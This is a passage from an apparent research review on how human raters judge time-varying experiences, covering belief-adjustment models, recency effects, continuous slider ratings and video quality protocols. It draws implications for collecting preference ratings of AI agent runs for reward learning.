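The belief-adjustment model, which Hogarth and Einhorn published in 1992, puts the idea of a running opinion into equations. It comes from research on judgment, where the evidence might be testimony or a company's accounts, so it is closer than picture quality to what a rater finds in a transcript. Farmer, in *Accumulating Evidence Based on Estimation Theory and Human Psychology*, sets out the two equations. Let $S_k$ be the strength of a belief, between 0 and 1, after the $k$th piece of evidence. Let $s(x_k)$ be the person's evaluation of that piece and $R$ the reference point they compare it with. Evidence at or below the reference point lowers the belief:

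$$S_k = S_{k-1} + \alpha\, S_{k-1}\,[s(x_k) - R]$$

Evidence above the reference point raises it:

$$S_k = S_{k-1} + \beta\,(1 - S_{k-1})\,[s(x_k) - R]$$

The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ express how sensitive the person is to bad and good news, respectively. Bad news lowers a strong belief more than a weak one, and good news raises it less. Ibrahim and Shehata (1993) call this a contrast or surprise effect in *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*.

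The contrast effect makes order matter. With a starting belief of 0.5, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set to 1, and $R$ set to 0, a good item worth 0.4 and a bad item worth −0.4 are equally strong, but the later one has more influence on the final belief. If the good item comes first, the belief rises to 0.70 and then falls to 0.42. If the bad item comes first, the belief falls to 0.30 and then rises to 0.58.

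These equations describe someone who revises their opinion after every item. The model makes different predictions for people who answer only at the end. *Speak Last and Step-by-Step*, by Qiao and Lagnado, summarises the model as predicting that people who judge a short, simple series at the end give more weight to the beginning, while people who judge it step by step give more weight to the end. In complex tasks, both groups are predicted to give more weight to the end, because combining many items at once strains memory and people who answer only at the end fall back on revising their opinion as they read.

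Hogarth and Einhorn expected the weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to decline over a long series as people become more committed to their beliefs, so late items would move the opinion less. A 30-minute transcript is complex, which favours the end, but it is also long, which favours the beginning. We can't tell from the model which tendency is stronger without measuring how fast the weights decline.

Experiments only partly support the model. Tubbs, Messier and Knechel, in *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process*, found that order made no significant difference when all the evidence pointed the same way. When the evidence was mixed, one experiment found a recency effect only with step-by-step judgments, while another found it both with those and with a single judgment at the end.

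Qiao and Lagnado gave 159 people a criminal case with four pieces of evidence for the prosecution and four for the defence. Those who judged after every piece put the probability of guilt at 67% when the prosecution came last and 48% when the defence did. Those who judged only after each complete set showed no significant order effect, although the model predicts one for a task this complex. Qiao and Lagnado suggest that these people may have built a coherent story from the evidence, in which case its order would matter little. In a second study, 93 people judged the first set piece by piece and the second all at once, and the order effect was not significant (61% against 55%).

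Television viewers did almost the opposite. In Hands and Avons's experiments, viewers showed a recency effect when they rated at the end but not when they rated continuously. The model doesn't predict this pattern, even though Hands and Avons used it to interpret their results. Part of the explanation may be that a mock juror who answers step by step judges the whole case so far, whereas a viewer with a slider reports how the picture looks now and doesn't have to combine anything until later. If that's right, asking raters of an agent run "how good is this step?" could produce the opposite bias from asking "how good is the run so far?"

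### Tests on short clips

On short clips, the plain mean of moment-by-moment ratings predicts the overall rating well. Seshadrinathan and Bovik averaged viewers' slider ratings, leaving out the first second while viewers were still reacting, and found that this mean correlated at 0.96 with the viewers' final scores. Rules that gave later moments more weight did worse. However, a viewer who has just held a slider around one position for ten seconds may repeat that position when asked for an overall score.

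Yet the hysteresis rule improved automatic quality measures tested on the same clips. For a measure called MOVIE, the rank correlation with viewers' final scores rose from 0.79 with a plain mean over time to 0.84 with the hysteresis rule. The two findings are compatible because they start from different data. A plain mean is enough for slider ratings because they already include the viewer's sharp reactions and slow recoveries, but frame scores from software don't, so the pooling rule has to add them. When studies disagree about whether the mean is best, it's worth checking whether each one averaged viewers' ratings or software scores.

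In *Perceptual Experience of Time-Varying Video Quality*, Rehman and Wang compressed four 5-second scenes at three quality levels each. People rated these 12 clips, then rated longer videos made by joining the clips, all without sliders. Rehman and Wang used Kendall's correlation to measure how well different rules ranked the 108 videos with three scenes. A value of 1 means a rule puts every pair of videos in the same order as the viewers did, and 0 means it does no better than chance.

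The plain mean of the scene ratings scored 0.79, which corresponds to ordering about 90% of pairs correctly. Weights that rose towards the end scored 0.73, and weights that fell scored 0.66. The worst scene alone scored 0.62 and the last scene alone scored 0.44. These two rules were at a disadvantage because each takes its prediction from one of the 12 original clips, so it can produce at most 12 different values to rank 108 videos. The comparison between different sets of weights is fairer, and equal weights scored highest in it.

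Rehman and Wang's own rule scored highest, at 0.84. Under this rule, viewers keep their opinion until the quality changes noticeably between scenes, and a drop then lowers it more than an equal rise raises it. The rule fits how participants described their own scoring, but Rehman and Wang developed it after studying these same ratings. In a later comparison on longer video streams (1 to 6 minutes), it had the lowest correlation of all the models tested.

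Tu and colleagues tried their twelve pooling methods on two large collections of amateur video, using five programs to score the frames. On one collection, none of the more elaborate methods significantly beat the plain mean. On the other, percentile pooling, hysteresis and a similar method that gives bad frames more weight improved the correlation with viewers' ratings by about 0.03 on average. The second collection had more camera motion, which Tu and colleagues think made quality vary more within each clip. If quality hardly changes during a clip, every sensible rule gives nearly the same rating. Focusing on the worst frames can also lower the correlation. With one program, percentile pooling reduced the rank correlation on the first collection from 0.75 to 0.70.

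Neither primacy nor recency weighting helped much in that study, but the clips were only 8 to 10 seconds long. With Hamberg and de Ridder's 26-second time constant, the first instant of a 10-second clip has 68% of the weight of the last, so their rule weights moments nearly equally at that length. Tu and colleagues tested a much steeper recency rule, with a time constant of 100 frames, or a little over 3 seconds at 30 frames per second. Its failure to help much is therefore weak evidence against a slower recency effect.

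Their test of power means is also less relevant than it looks. They applied a power of 2 to quality scores, which emphasises the best frames if a higher score means a better picture, whereas Hamberg and de Ridder's power of 3 emphasises the worst impairments.

### Tests on streams of several minutes

Tran, Pham Ngoc and colleagues (2021), in *Cumulative Quality Modeling for HTTP Adaptive Streaming*, studied longer videos. They made twelve silent 6-minute streams whose quality varied with recorded mobile network speeds. They cut each stream off after 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 minutes, which gave 72 test videos. Viewers scored each video once, after it ended. After screening, each video had 23 valid ratings, and the test took about 160 hours of viewing and rating.

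The model slides a window of 50 or 60 seconds along the stream and scores each position, taking into account the switches in quality inside the window. It then combines four summaries of these window scores:

$$Q = 0.31\,Q_{\text{last}} + 0.37\,Q_{\text{average}} + 0.31\,Q_{\text{worst}} + 0.01\,Q_{\text{best}}$$

Suppose a stream has a quality of 4 except for one minute at 2. Moving that minute from the beginning to the end changes only the score of the last window, so the predicted rating falls by 0.31 × 2, or about 0.6 of a grade.

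Tran and colleagues interpret the formula as support for the peak-end rule, because the worst and last windows together have 62% of the weight. But the average has the largest single weight, and a peak-end rule without it would leave out more than a third of the total. Their "moments" also last almost a minute, which fits the earlier finding by Scharbert and colleagues that longer phases influence a retrospective judgment more than single moments do.

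The weights are given to two decimal places, but they are less certain than that. A stream with a terrible minute also tends to have a lower average, so fitting can't cleanly separate the two influences. The first 50 seconds had a small effect with a p-value of 0.007, which many researchers would call significant, but Tran and colleagues used a strict threshold of 0.001 and concluded that the beginning had no significant effect. Other studies they cite found that the beginning mattered, and one earlier model gave the first third of a session the most weight.

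To test the model, they repeatedly fitted it to three of the six source videos and predicted the ratings of the other three. Its predictions had an average correlation of 0.94 with viewers' ratings. A simpler, preliminary version reached 0.93, the next best models reached 0.91, and Rehman and Wang's rule reached 0.63. For 1-minute videos, most models had correlations of at least 0.92, but correlations tended to fall as the videos got longer. The choice of pooling rule therefore seems to matter more for long sequences. On a separate set of fifteen 4-minute sessions, though, the new model only tied with ITU's standard model for streaming, at 0.92.

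A model that averaged predicted slider ratings over the whole stream reached only 0.72. Tran and colleagues suggest that plain averaging may be the cause, though they also cite an earlier streaming study in which averaging over the whole session worked well. The model also used a different method to score individual moments, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of averaging.

The 6-minute results are hard to reconcile with a fixed 26-second constant. Under Hamberg and de Ridder's weights, the last 50 seconds of a 6-minute stream would get 85% of the total weight. In Tran and colleagues' formula, the last window gets 31%, plus its small share of the average, and a bad minute near the start still lowers the rating through the average and the worst window. With the 26-second constant, a 24-minute film with 20 bad minutes followed by 4 flawless ones would have an overall impairment of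 less than 5% of the fault's size, which is hard to believe. Hamberg and de Ridder tested nothing longer than 3 minutes, so their constant probably applies only up to that length.

### Why a high correlation can hide a large bias

The plain mean's correlation of 0.96 with the ratings is compatible with experiments in which moving a fault changed the rating by half a grade. Suppose the average quality of a set of videos has a standard deviation of one grade, and that half of the videos gain a quarter of a grade because their faults come early, while the other half lose as much because their faults come late. The plain mean misses this effect completely, but it would still correlate at 0.97 with the ratings, because most of the variation comes from some videos being much better than others.

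Pooling studies usually report how well a rule works across a mix of good and bad videos, whereas recency experiments hold average quality constant and change only the order. Preference comparisons can resemble either. Almost any rule gives the same winner when one agent run succeeds and the other fails badly, but if two runs are about equally good on average, the rater's choice can depend on where the mistakes occur.

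## Should people rate while watching or after the end?

If ratings given after the end depend on where the faults fall, one remedy is to have people rate while they watch, before memory changes how much weight they give each moment. Television engineers developed Single Stimulus Continuous Quality Evaluation (SSCQE) partly for this reason. It yields hundreds of ratings per film instead of one, but each rating lags behind the moment it describes, and it isn't obvious how to combine the ratings.

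### How a slider test runs

The slider technique comes from research in the 1990s on image quality that varies over time. Researchers have since used it to rate speech, sharpness and the sense of depth in three-dimensional television, according to *Continuous assessment as a tool for monitoring temporal variations in subjective impressions* by de Ridder, Hamberg and IJsselsteijn. So people can probably use it for anything they are able to judge from moment to moment. For television, the procedure goes as follows:

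1. Each viewer gets a slider with 10 centimetres of travel, mounted on the desk. It has no spring, so it stays where the viewer leaves it. ITU asks for viewers who are not experts.
2. Each programme segment contains one kind of material, such as sport or news, at one setting, such as a particular bit rate. The segments follow one another without a break for 30 to 60 minutes.
3. At two readings a second, even the shortest segment allowed, five minutes, gives 600 readings per viewer. The consortium behind SSCQE chose this rate after preliminary studies of how fast viewers' ratings recover, as Alpert and Evain explain.
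4. The laboratory averages the viewers' readings at each half second and groups the averages into blocks of 10 seconds. It discards the first block after each change of programme or setting, because the previous material still affects it.
5. The laboratory then counts how many blocks fall at each level of quality. The result might be that the picture scored below 40 out of 100 for a tenth of the time.

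This procedure does not produce an overall score. In 1997, Alpert and Evain described a later stage that would combine the readings into a single number, weighting them to imitate memory. That stage was still under study in ITU's 2023 text, so anyone who wants to rank two films from their slider traces has to choose a rule for pooling the readings.

ITU removes unreliable viewers in two steps. The first finds people whose ratings are far too high or too low. In each 10-second window, the laboratory checks whether a viewer's score falls within two standard deviations of the panel's mean, or within a wider band if the scores are not normally distributed. It drops anyone who is above the band in more than 20% of the windows, or below it in more than 20%.

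In the second step, the laboratory looks for viewers who move the slider the wrong way. It shifts each viewer's scores so that their average for a programme matches the panel's, which removes constant harshness or generosity. It then drops viewers whose scores still fall outside the band in more than 10% of the windows and are too high about as often as too low. Someone who moves the slider up whenever the picture gets worse would show this pattern. A slow viewer would usually pass, because a delay of a few seconds makes little difference to a 10-second average.

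### Late readings and blurred averages

Slanina, Kratochvíl and colleagues (2012), in *Analysis of Temporal Effects in Quality Assessment of High Definition Video*, measured how slowly viewers respond to changes in quality. They showed 15 students a series of short clips of varying quality. When a clip was better than the one before, the students waited about a second, then took about 5 seconds to move the slider up. When it was worse, they took about 6 seconds to move it down. This slightly reverses hysteresis, in which viewers react faster to a drop. But hysteresis describes how ratings recover after a fault within a clip, and these students were judging new material each time.

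In *Comparing subjective video quality testing methodologies* (Pinson and Wolf, 2003), viewers needed about 6 to 8 seconds to settle when a poor picture gave way to a perfect one. *Continuous Assessment of Image Quality* (de Ridder and Hamberg, 1997) concluded instead that people can follow changes in quality almost instantaneously. It compared slider readings for one sequence with separate ratings of very short fragments of it, each played forwards and then backwards. The size of the changes may explain the disagreement. Quality usually varies less within a sequence than between a bad clip and a perfect one, so viewers don't have to move the slider as far.

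If everyone had the same delay, a laboratory could shift all the traces back by that amount. But ITU warns that differences in delay between viewers may affect the results. Suppose picture quality drops from 80 to 30 for 4 seconds, and every viewer traces this dip perfectly but with a delay of between 1 and 7 seconds, spread evenly across the panel. At most two thirds of the sliders are down at once, so the panel's average falls only to 47, and its dip lasts 10 seconds. The average over the whole film is still correct, but the worst moment scores 17 points higher than every viewer rated it.

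If a fault comes at the very end, slow viewers may not move the slider before the film stops. A slider trace can therefore understate late faults, which retrospective ratings tend to overstate.

Pinson and Wolf also worried that viewers who concentrate on moving the slider in the right direction could lose track of where it stands on the scale, causing their ratings to drift. Aldridge and colleagues found no drift in their 24-minute slider tests. But Slanina and colleagues found that slider ratings given during a clip correlated less strongly with VQM, an automatic measure of picture damage, than ratings given after it (−0.51 compared with −0.79, negative because a higher VQM means a worse picture). They concluded that people use a slider to show whether the picture has become better or worse, and that the slider's position is a poor guide to absolute quality.

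Judging by their own measurements, some of the poor correlation is probably due to lag. They averaged the slider readings from the fifth second of each clip onwards, when many viewers would still have been moving the slider, and the shortest clip lasted only 6 seconds.

### How far back a slider reading reaches

Pinson and Wolf tested whether slider ratings agree with those from older methods, in which people judge a short clip after it ends. They took clips from six earlier experiments. In five of these, viewers had compared each impaired clip with the original, and in the sixth they had used a slider. A new panel of 20 viewers rated 185 of the clips with a slider in a 30-minute test. Pinson and Wolf joined the clips, each 8 or 9 seconds long, into 45-second sequences, ordered so that quality would fall gradually and viewers would not have to make large adjustments.

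They used only the last reading for each clip, when the slider had had time to settle. They then subtracted the viewer's reading for an undamaged copy of the same clip, which appeared unannounced elsewhere in the session. The resulting scores correlated with the original ones at 0.936.

This figure is slightly inflated because Pinson and Wolf rescaled the scores from each old experiment to fit the new ones before pooling them. Rescaling does not affect the correlations within single experiments, which ranged from 0.78 to 0.96. The lowest, 0.78, came from an experiment with only high-quality clips, so there was little variation to predict. That experiment's typical error, about 5 points out of 100, was the second smallest of the six.

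Four laboratories had originally rated the clips in one of the experiments. The new slider scores correlated with the ratings from three of them (0.90 to 0.93) nearly as strongly as those three laboratories' ratings correlated with one another (0.91 to 0.94). The fourth laboratory was an outlier.

The largest errors came from the order of the clips. Half of the viewers saw the test material in one order and half in another. One group saw a clip from a VHS tape near the start, before any studio-quality video outside the training session, and several of them rated it as perfect. The other group saw it later and gave it scores closer to the original ones. Pinson and Wolf recommend a different random order for every viewer, so that such effects average out.

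They then looked at how much earlier video affects a slider rating. In most of the original experiments, people had judged isolated clips of 8 or 9 seconds, while the new viewers saw them in a continuous stream. If earlier video had strongly influenced the ratings, the two sets of scores should not have agreed so well. For 20 clips rated by slider in both tests, the correlation was low during the first 3 seconds but stayed between 0.92 and 0.94 from the seventh second onwards.

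A third analysis used the two presentation orders. Each moment of video had a different past for each group, so any lasting influence of the past should have made their ratings differ. Let $y_1(t)$ and $y_2(t)$ be the two groups' average readings for the same moment of the same clip. The model predicts the second group's reading from the first group's, plus what each group's slider showed $x$ seconds earlier:

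$$y_2(t) \approx w_0 + w_1\,y_1(t) + w_2\,[y_1(t)-y_1(t-x)] + w_3\,[y_2(t-x)-y_1(t-x)]$$

The $w_2$ term removes the influence of the first group's past, and the $w_3$ term adds the influence of the second group's. Both weights fell to zero by the time $x$ reached about 14 seconds. The result was similar for a continuous one-minute scene of dancers, which suggests that it wasn't caused by viewers starting afresh at each cut to a new scene. Pinson and Wolf concluded that their viewers used at most the last 9 to 15 seconds of video, and that slider tests with short clips could replace some of the more complicated methods.

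Pinson and Wolf had encouraged viewers to respond to rapid changes, however, and acknowledged that other instructions might give other results. Part of the 15 seconds may reflect the delay in moving the slider rather than memory. If people take 6 to 8 seconds to settle it, earlier pictures will influence its position for that long even if nobody remembers them. People can also remember a fault for longer than 15 seconds, since the deepest dips in Aldridge and colleagues' 24-minute tests still affected the overall judgment at the end. Pinson and Wolf's viewers seem to have used the slider to report how the picture looked at that moment or very recently, rather than how good the film had been so far.

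### Minute-long videos with both kinds of rating

Bampis, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Study of Temporal Effects on Subjective Video Quality of Experience*, collected both kinds of rating for longer videos. In the LIVE-Netflix study, as it is known, 56 people watched videos of at least a minute on a phone. They moved a rating bar below the picture while each video played, then used the same bar to give an overall score after it ended. The study used 112 videos made from 14 originals, and each person rated 88 of them over three sessions.

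Each original appeared in eight versions. Seven imitated ways a streaming player might respond when the connection slows from 250 to 100 kilobits per second for 22 seconds. In one, the video froze for 8 seconds. In another, it froze twice for almost 7 seconds, and in a third it kept playing at a very low bit rate. The eighth version played at a constant 500 kilobits per second without interruption.

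Viewers consistently gave the eighth version the best overall scores, but many of the differences among the other seven were not statistically significant. The averaged slider ratings distinguished these seven better. For instance, the version with two freezes was rated significantly worse than the four versions in which the player had some video in reserve when the connection slowed.

Bampis and colleagues attributed the similar overall scores to the recency effect and duration neglect. Viewers gave those scores after watching more than 15 or 20 seconds of normal playback since the last fault. But the comparison between the two kinds of rating is not quite fair, because for five of the seven impaired versions, Bampis and colleagues averaged only the slider readings from after the connection slowed. This left out an opening stretch without freezes or drops in bit rate. If a freeze lowers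 the slider by 30 points for 10 seconds, it lowers the average over 60 seconds by 5 points but the average over the last 40 seconds by 7.5.

The average of the slider readings over the whole video correlated well with the overall scores. At least some of the extra detail therefore came from choosing which part of the readings to analyse. Being able to choose is still an advantage of continuous ratings, because a single overall score doesn't show how people rated the last 40 seconds.

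*Towards Perceptually Optimized End-to-end Adaptive Video Streaming* provides clearer evidence that overall scores leave out some of what viewers report while watching. 65 people rated clips of about 25 seconds produced by four streaming algorithms. The slider ratings they gave while watching showed clear differences between the algorithms during the first 12 seconds, but the overall scores they gave afterward were similar. Viewers may have forgotten the poor start, or remembered it and decided that it didn't matter much.

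Long videos also make it harder to identify careless viewers, because somebody can pay attention to one video and drift off during the next. When Bampis and colleagues tried a standard screening rule on the overall scores, it marked seven of the 56 people as outliers. Discarding everything those people had rated seemed wasteful, so they compared slider traces video by video, using a method called dynamic time warping. It stretches parts of two curves in time to find the best match between them, then measures the remaining difference. In its usual form, the cost of matching the first $i$ readings of trace $a$ to the first $j$ readings of trace $b$ is

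$$C(i,j) = |a_i - b_j| + \min\{\,C(i-1,j),\; C(i,j-1),\; C(i-1,j-1)\,\}$$

If two viewers' ratings show the same dip two seconds apart, the distance between them is close to zero, while a viewer who never moves the slider is far from almost everyone else. Bampis and colleagues limited the stretching in time to 10% of the length of the segment they compared. They added up each viewer's distances from all the others and removed the outliers for that video only.

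They did not use time warping to line up the traces before averaging them. Time warping aligns only two traces at a time and may change their length, so it doesn't directly yield an average for a whole panel. Their average curves are therefore still blurred by differing delays. In the later study of 25-second clips, removing outlying traces made no significant difference to the average, but each clip had at least 22 raters. In preference collection, an item may have only one or two raters, so a single inattentive person would distort the result much more.

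### Does continuous rating remove the recency effect?

In experiments by Hands and Avons, the recency effect disappeared for 30-second sequences when viewers rated continuously. The LIVE-Netflix viewers also rated continuously, but their overall scores seemed to depend most on the end. Bampis and colleagues averaged the slider readings over 10-second windows and correlated each window's average with the overall score. The correlation was strongest for the most recent windows, which they interpreted as a recency effect.

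Video length probably doesn't fully explain why the results differ. The LIVE-Netflix videos were at least twice as long as Hands and Avons's sequences, so continuous rating may protect against the recency effect for half a minute but not for a whole one. But viewers in the study of 25-second clips also used a slider, and the correlation between their slider ratings and their overall scores rose from 0.58 in the fifth second to 0.94 in the twenty-fifth. If length were the only difference, that study's results should have resembled Hands and Avons's.

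The position of the faults matters more. Hands and Avons compared sequences that had their worst part at the beginning to sequences that had it at the end. In the LIVE-Netflix videos the faults came in the middle, and in the 25-second clips most of the freezes came early, while the player was still filling its buffer. Neither streaming study moved the same fault from one end of a video to the other, so neither directly tested whether position changes the rating.

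They relied on correlations instead, and these can rise towards the end without any recency effect. Suppose a viewer weights every moment equally and uses the slider to show their average opinion so far. If quality varies independently from moment to moment, the correlation between the slider reading after $n$ of $N$ moments and the final score is $\sqrt{n/N}$. This is 0.58 a third of the way through and 1 at the end, when the reading includes every moment. Real viewers probably don't use the slider quite like this, but even Pinson and Wolf's limit of 15 seconds covers more than half of a 25-second clip.

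Early readings also predict poorly for reasons unrelated to memory. Many viewers are still moving the slider into place in the fifth second of a clip. In the LIVE-Netflix study, five of the seven impaired versions started at the same bit rate, so the opening seconds could not predict how viewers would rank those five.

Some LIVE-Netflix results count against a simple recency effect. The correlation between the ratings in a window and the overall score fell as the window moved back from the end, but rose again for windows more than about 45 seconds back. Bampis and colleagues suggested that the faults in between had made the ratings erratic, because people reacted to them at different speeds. For the version with two freezes, even the most recent windows correlated much less with the overall score. Viewers apparently still marked the video down for the freezes after normal playback had resumed.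 Fredrickson and Kahneman's evidence is also only correlational. Their film viewers rated continuously, and their overall ratings were still related to their ratings of the final moments.

Research on pain offers a more controlled comparison. In *Combining Experiences Over Time*, Ariely (1998) applied heat to the forearms of 20 people in patterns lasting 10 or 14 seconds. Some patterns were mirror images, with the same total heat but one ending hot and the other mild. People rated the patterns that ended hot as more painful, by about one standard deviation of their ratings. In a second experiment, which used pressure instead of heat, reporting pain continuously moderated people's overall evaluations. Perhaps people who have to keep reporting an experience divide it into parts and then weigh the parts more evenly.

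Hands and Avons's result is therefore better evidence than the correlations from streaming. Continuous rating probably weakens the recency effect in sequences of up to half a minute, but it is unclear whether it does so over several minutes. An experiment could settle this by placing the same freeze near the beginning or the end of a five-minute video and giving only half of the viewers a slider.

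### What a slider trace could teach a reward function

None of these researchers fitted a reward function to slider ratings, so the consequences for reward learning are inferred from how people rate video. The main advantage of a slider trace is that it shows roughly where the quality changed. A slider yields 120 readings a minute for each video, while a preference comparison yields one answer for each pair of videos. But neighbouring readings are far from independent. If people need 6 to 8 seconds to settle after a large change, a minute contains perhaps eight to ten separate judgments.

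Researchers also have to correct for the delay. If a program matches each reading to the frame on screen at that moment, it will penalise the good frames that follow a fault. At 24 frames per second, a delay of 6 seconds is 144 frames. Shifting the trace back and averaging over blocks of several seconds would help, but make the ratings less precise. A slider is useless for very short clips. The robot clips that Christiano and colleagues used in 2017 lasted 1.5 seconds, so they would have ended soon after the rater's hand started to move.

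Changes in the slider's position are probably more trustworthy than the position itself. People rated a VHS tape as perfect because they had seen little that was better, so they noticed nothing wrong with it. A reward function fitted to raw positions would learn these effects of viewing order along with real preferences. Fitting it to the rises and falls within each trace would avoid some of this, but would also discard real differences in overall quality between videos.

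Averaging a slider trace weights every moment equally, so a fault counts in proportion to how long it lasts, whereas people who rate after the end largely neglect duration. The better choice depends on what the system is for. If a streaming company wants customers to remember the film as good, the retrospective rating is the right target. If it wants to reduce the time they spend looking at a bad picture, the slider average is closer to what it needs.

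Rating on the spot is weaker still for agent runs, because an agent's mistake, unlike a damaged picture in a video, may look harmless until a test fails forty steps later. A rater working step by step would give the faulty step a good mark, and training on that mark would reward the mistake. Readers of transcripts set their own pace, so the nearest equivalent of a slider would be a mark for each step, which the rater could revise after seeing the outcome. Rating along the way can change the overall verdict, so it would be safer to collect step marks and overall verdicts from different people, at least until someone has measured the size of this effect.

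## Should people rate one sequence or compare two, and how long should it be?

In *Research Related to New Audiovisual Quality Recommendation, 2011* (2011), the Institute for Telecommunication Sciences, an American government laboratory, called the slider test the fastest method because viewers never stop to vote. But it noted that researchers were not keen on it, perhaps because the results are harder to analyse. Most laboratories instead ask for one answer per clip or pair of clips, as reward learning does. They must then decide whether people should judge clips alone or in pairs, and how much video to show before each answer.

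### Five ways to ask for one answer

Video laboratories mainly use five protocols of this kind:

| Protocol | What the rater sees | What the laboratory records |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute rating | One clip, once | A grade from 1 ("bad") to 5 ("excellent") |
| Rating against a shown reference | The original, then the damaged copy, once or twice each | A grade for the damage, from 1 ("very annoying") to 5 ("imperceptible") |
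| Double-stimulus quality scale | The original and the copy in a hidden order, usually twice each (A, B, A, B) | A mark for each on a continuous scale. The score is the difference |
| Direct comparison scale | Two versions of a scene in random order, once each | A grade for the second relative to the first, from −3 ("much worse") to +3 ("much better") |
| Plain pair comparison | Two versions, one after the other or side by side | Which one is better |

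Reward learning uses plain pair comparison, sometimes with an option for a tie. Video engineers compare versions of the same scene, so any difference comes from the processing. But two agent runs or generated videos can differ in every detail, so the rater has to decide which differences matter.

When people rate a video against a shown reference, ITU suggests showing the original for 10 seconds, grey for 3 and the copy for 10, then allowing 5 to 11 seconds to vote, which takes about half a minute in all. The Institute for Telecommunication Sciences describes an experiment by Tominaga and colleagues in which the same people rated the same videos with several protocols. Each rating took 12 seconds with absolute rating, 20 with a shown reference and 41 with the double-stimulus scale. People also found absolute rating the easiest, scoring it 4.33 out of 5 for ease, compared with 3.31 for the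 double-stimulus scale.

The scores from all the protocols correlated very strongly, but the videos covered a wide range of quality, and people can tell a very good picture from a very bad one with almost any protocol. The correlation therefore doesn't make absolute rating the obvious choice.

### Close contests

Naderi and Cutler (2025), in *Comparative Study of Subjective Video Quality Assessment Test Methods in Crowdsourcing*, looked at smaller differences. Online raters judged 15 videos of people talking to a camera, damaged in ways typical of video calls. Some studies used the direct comparison scale, and others used absolute rating with a hidden reference, where the undamaged original appears unlabeled among the clips. Each damaged copy's score is the rater's grade for it, minus their grade for the original, plus 5.

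Absolute rating was about twice as fast as the comparison scale, and for good-quality originals the two protocols' average scores for each type of damage correlated at 0.97. Naderi and Cutler then asked people directly which looked better in each of five pairs of settings that matter when a video service chooses its bit rates, such as 720p video at 2.7 and at 4.9 megabits per second. With good originals, the comparison scale agreed with the direct choice on all five pairs, but absolute rating agreed on only two. With mediocre originals, the comparison scale agreed on three pairs and absolute rating on one.

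The poor result with good originals probably isn't due to too few ratings, since each setting had about 200 absolute ratings on average. But five pairs is a very small sample. The comparison scale and the direct choice are also such similar tasks that they may share some errors, so agreement between them doesn't prove either is right.

Subtracting the original's score may be part of the problem with mediocre originals. If a rater gives a good original a 5, damaged copies can score anywhere from 1 to 5. If the original gets a 3, even the worst possible copy scores 1 − 3 + 5 = 3, so damaged copies can only score from 3 to 5. Naderi and Cutler found that raters' scores bunched together for these videos.

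Absolute rating also needs a large panel. Fora Soft, a video software company, quotes 2023 ITU guidance that absolute rating rarely resolves differences smaller than 0.5 of a grade with 24 raters, 0.7 with 15, or 1.5 with 6. A laboratory with 15 raters could therefore miss the half-grade recency effect that Aldridge and colleagues found in 1995. Even 33 raters may be too few for fine decisions. *Video Quality Assessment for Resolution Cross-Over in Live Sports* (2025) simulated absolute ratings from 33 people and found that they could give a badly wrong estimate of the point at which a higher resolution starts to look better.

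A second clip can also reveal faults that people would miss if they saw only the first. The Institute for Telecommunication Sciences gives the example of altered colours, which a viewer may blame on the lighting if they never see the original. A rater might not realise that an agent's bug fix is clumsy until they see a simpler one.

The drawback of comparison is the number of pairs. Judging 12 versions of a clip takes each person 12 absolute ratings, or 66 comparisons to cover every pair. ITU allows laboratories to use a sample of the pairs, and reward learning always uses one, because the Bradley–Terry model can place two items on one scale even if nobody compared them directly.

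### How earlier clips change a rating

Raters judge a clip partly by what they have just seen, which researchers call a context effect. For example, several of Pinson and Wolf's viewers rated a VHS recording as perfect because it came early in their session.

This affected the results for a whole batch of 20 clips from an older experiment, which included the VHS clips. For the group that saw VHS early, the new scores typically differed from the old ones by 12.4 points out of 100, compared with 8.0 for the group that saw it later. When Pinson and Wolf removed the five VHS clips, the first group's typical difference fell to 6.4. The viewers had seen studio-quality video during training, so seeing a good example at the start wasn't enough to keep their standards stable.

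ITU describes an experiment in which four laboratories in different countries showed the same test clips among others with mostly mild or mostly severe faults. Viewers could rate a clip lower among mild faults and higher among severe ones. The effect was strongest when they rated a copy against a reference, with each shown twice. It also occurred with a comparison method, so asking people to compare clips does not by itself remove context effects. Context probably changes how large a difference seems more easily than it changes which clip people prefer. If so, asking which clip is better would be safer than asking how much better it is.

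The double-stimulus quality scale showed no context effect, perhaps because anything that shifts both marks equally cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. But Pinson and Wolf found that viewers fairly often entered the two marks the wrong way round. For one clip, most viewers' difference scores were around 77, and one viewer's was −75. People can make the same mistake in a preference comparison by clicking "left" when they mean "right", and it can't be detected from a single answer.

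Laboratories have several remedies for context effects:

- **Hidden references.** Subtracting each viewer's rating of the unlabelled original removes part of their personal standard. In Pinson and Wolf's test, this raised the share of variance that the old and new scores had in common by about 5 percentage points.
- **Anchors.** The session includes some of the best and worst material, either labelled as such or mixed in unannounced, so that raters know the range.
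- **Practice items.** ITU recommends about five at the start of the first session and three at the start of later ones. The laboratory discards the answers.
- **A new random order for every rater.** *Subjective and Objective Quality Assessment of Banding Artifacts on Compressed Videos* (2025) used this for 160 videos.
- **Repetition.** In one version of absolute rating, people see all the clips three times in different orders, and only the last two rounds count. This makes the results depend less on order but takes 45 seconds per clip instead of 23.

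Randomizing the order corrects for context effects in a panel's average rating but not in individual ratings. If only one or two people judge each pair, as often happens in preference collection, the effect stays in their answers as noise, and the reward function must be fitted to many different pairs to average it out. This works only if the order is random. If raters see all the outputs of an early, weak model before those of a stronger one, their standards will shift as the quality of the outputs changes.

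Repeating the same material causes a different problem. *Evaluating experiment design with unrepeated scenes for video quality subjective assessment* (Janowski, Malfait and Pinson, 2019) describes the usual test as five to eight scenes, each processed in 10 to 30 ways, so a viewer sees each scene up to 30 times. Some of the study's viewers reported picking a particular spot in a scene and looking for damage there. Although each clip gets its own rating, people are comparing it with their memory of the others. Similarly, a rater who reads twenty attempts at the same software task may learn to check the step where most attempts fail, which would save time but could cause the rater to miss an unusual fault elsewhere.

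### Comparing two long items

When people watch two clips in sequence, they have to remember the first. By the end of a pair of 10-second clips with a 3-second gap, 23 seconds have passed since the first clip began. The delay is about two minutes for a pair of one-minute videos, and 40 minutes for two agent runs that each take 20 minutes to read.

Mercer Moss, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *On the Optimal Presentation Duration for Subjective Video Quality Assessment*, argued that the limits of working memory make showing clips in pairs less effective as clips get longer, but they tested no clips longer than 10 seconds. The ITU offers some support, reporting that memory can bias the double-stimulus scale when one rating covers a longer stretch of digital video, and that the bias was not significant for 10-second excerpts. Showing each pair twice helps people remember it, but two one-minute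 videos then take four minutes, so a half-hour session has room for only about seven comparisons.

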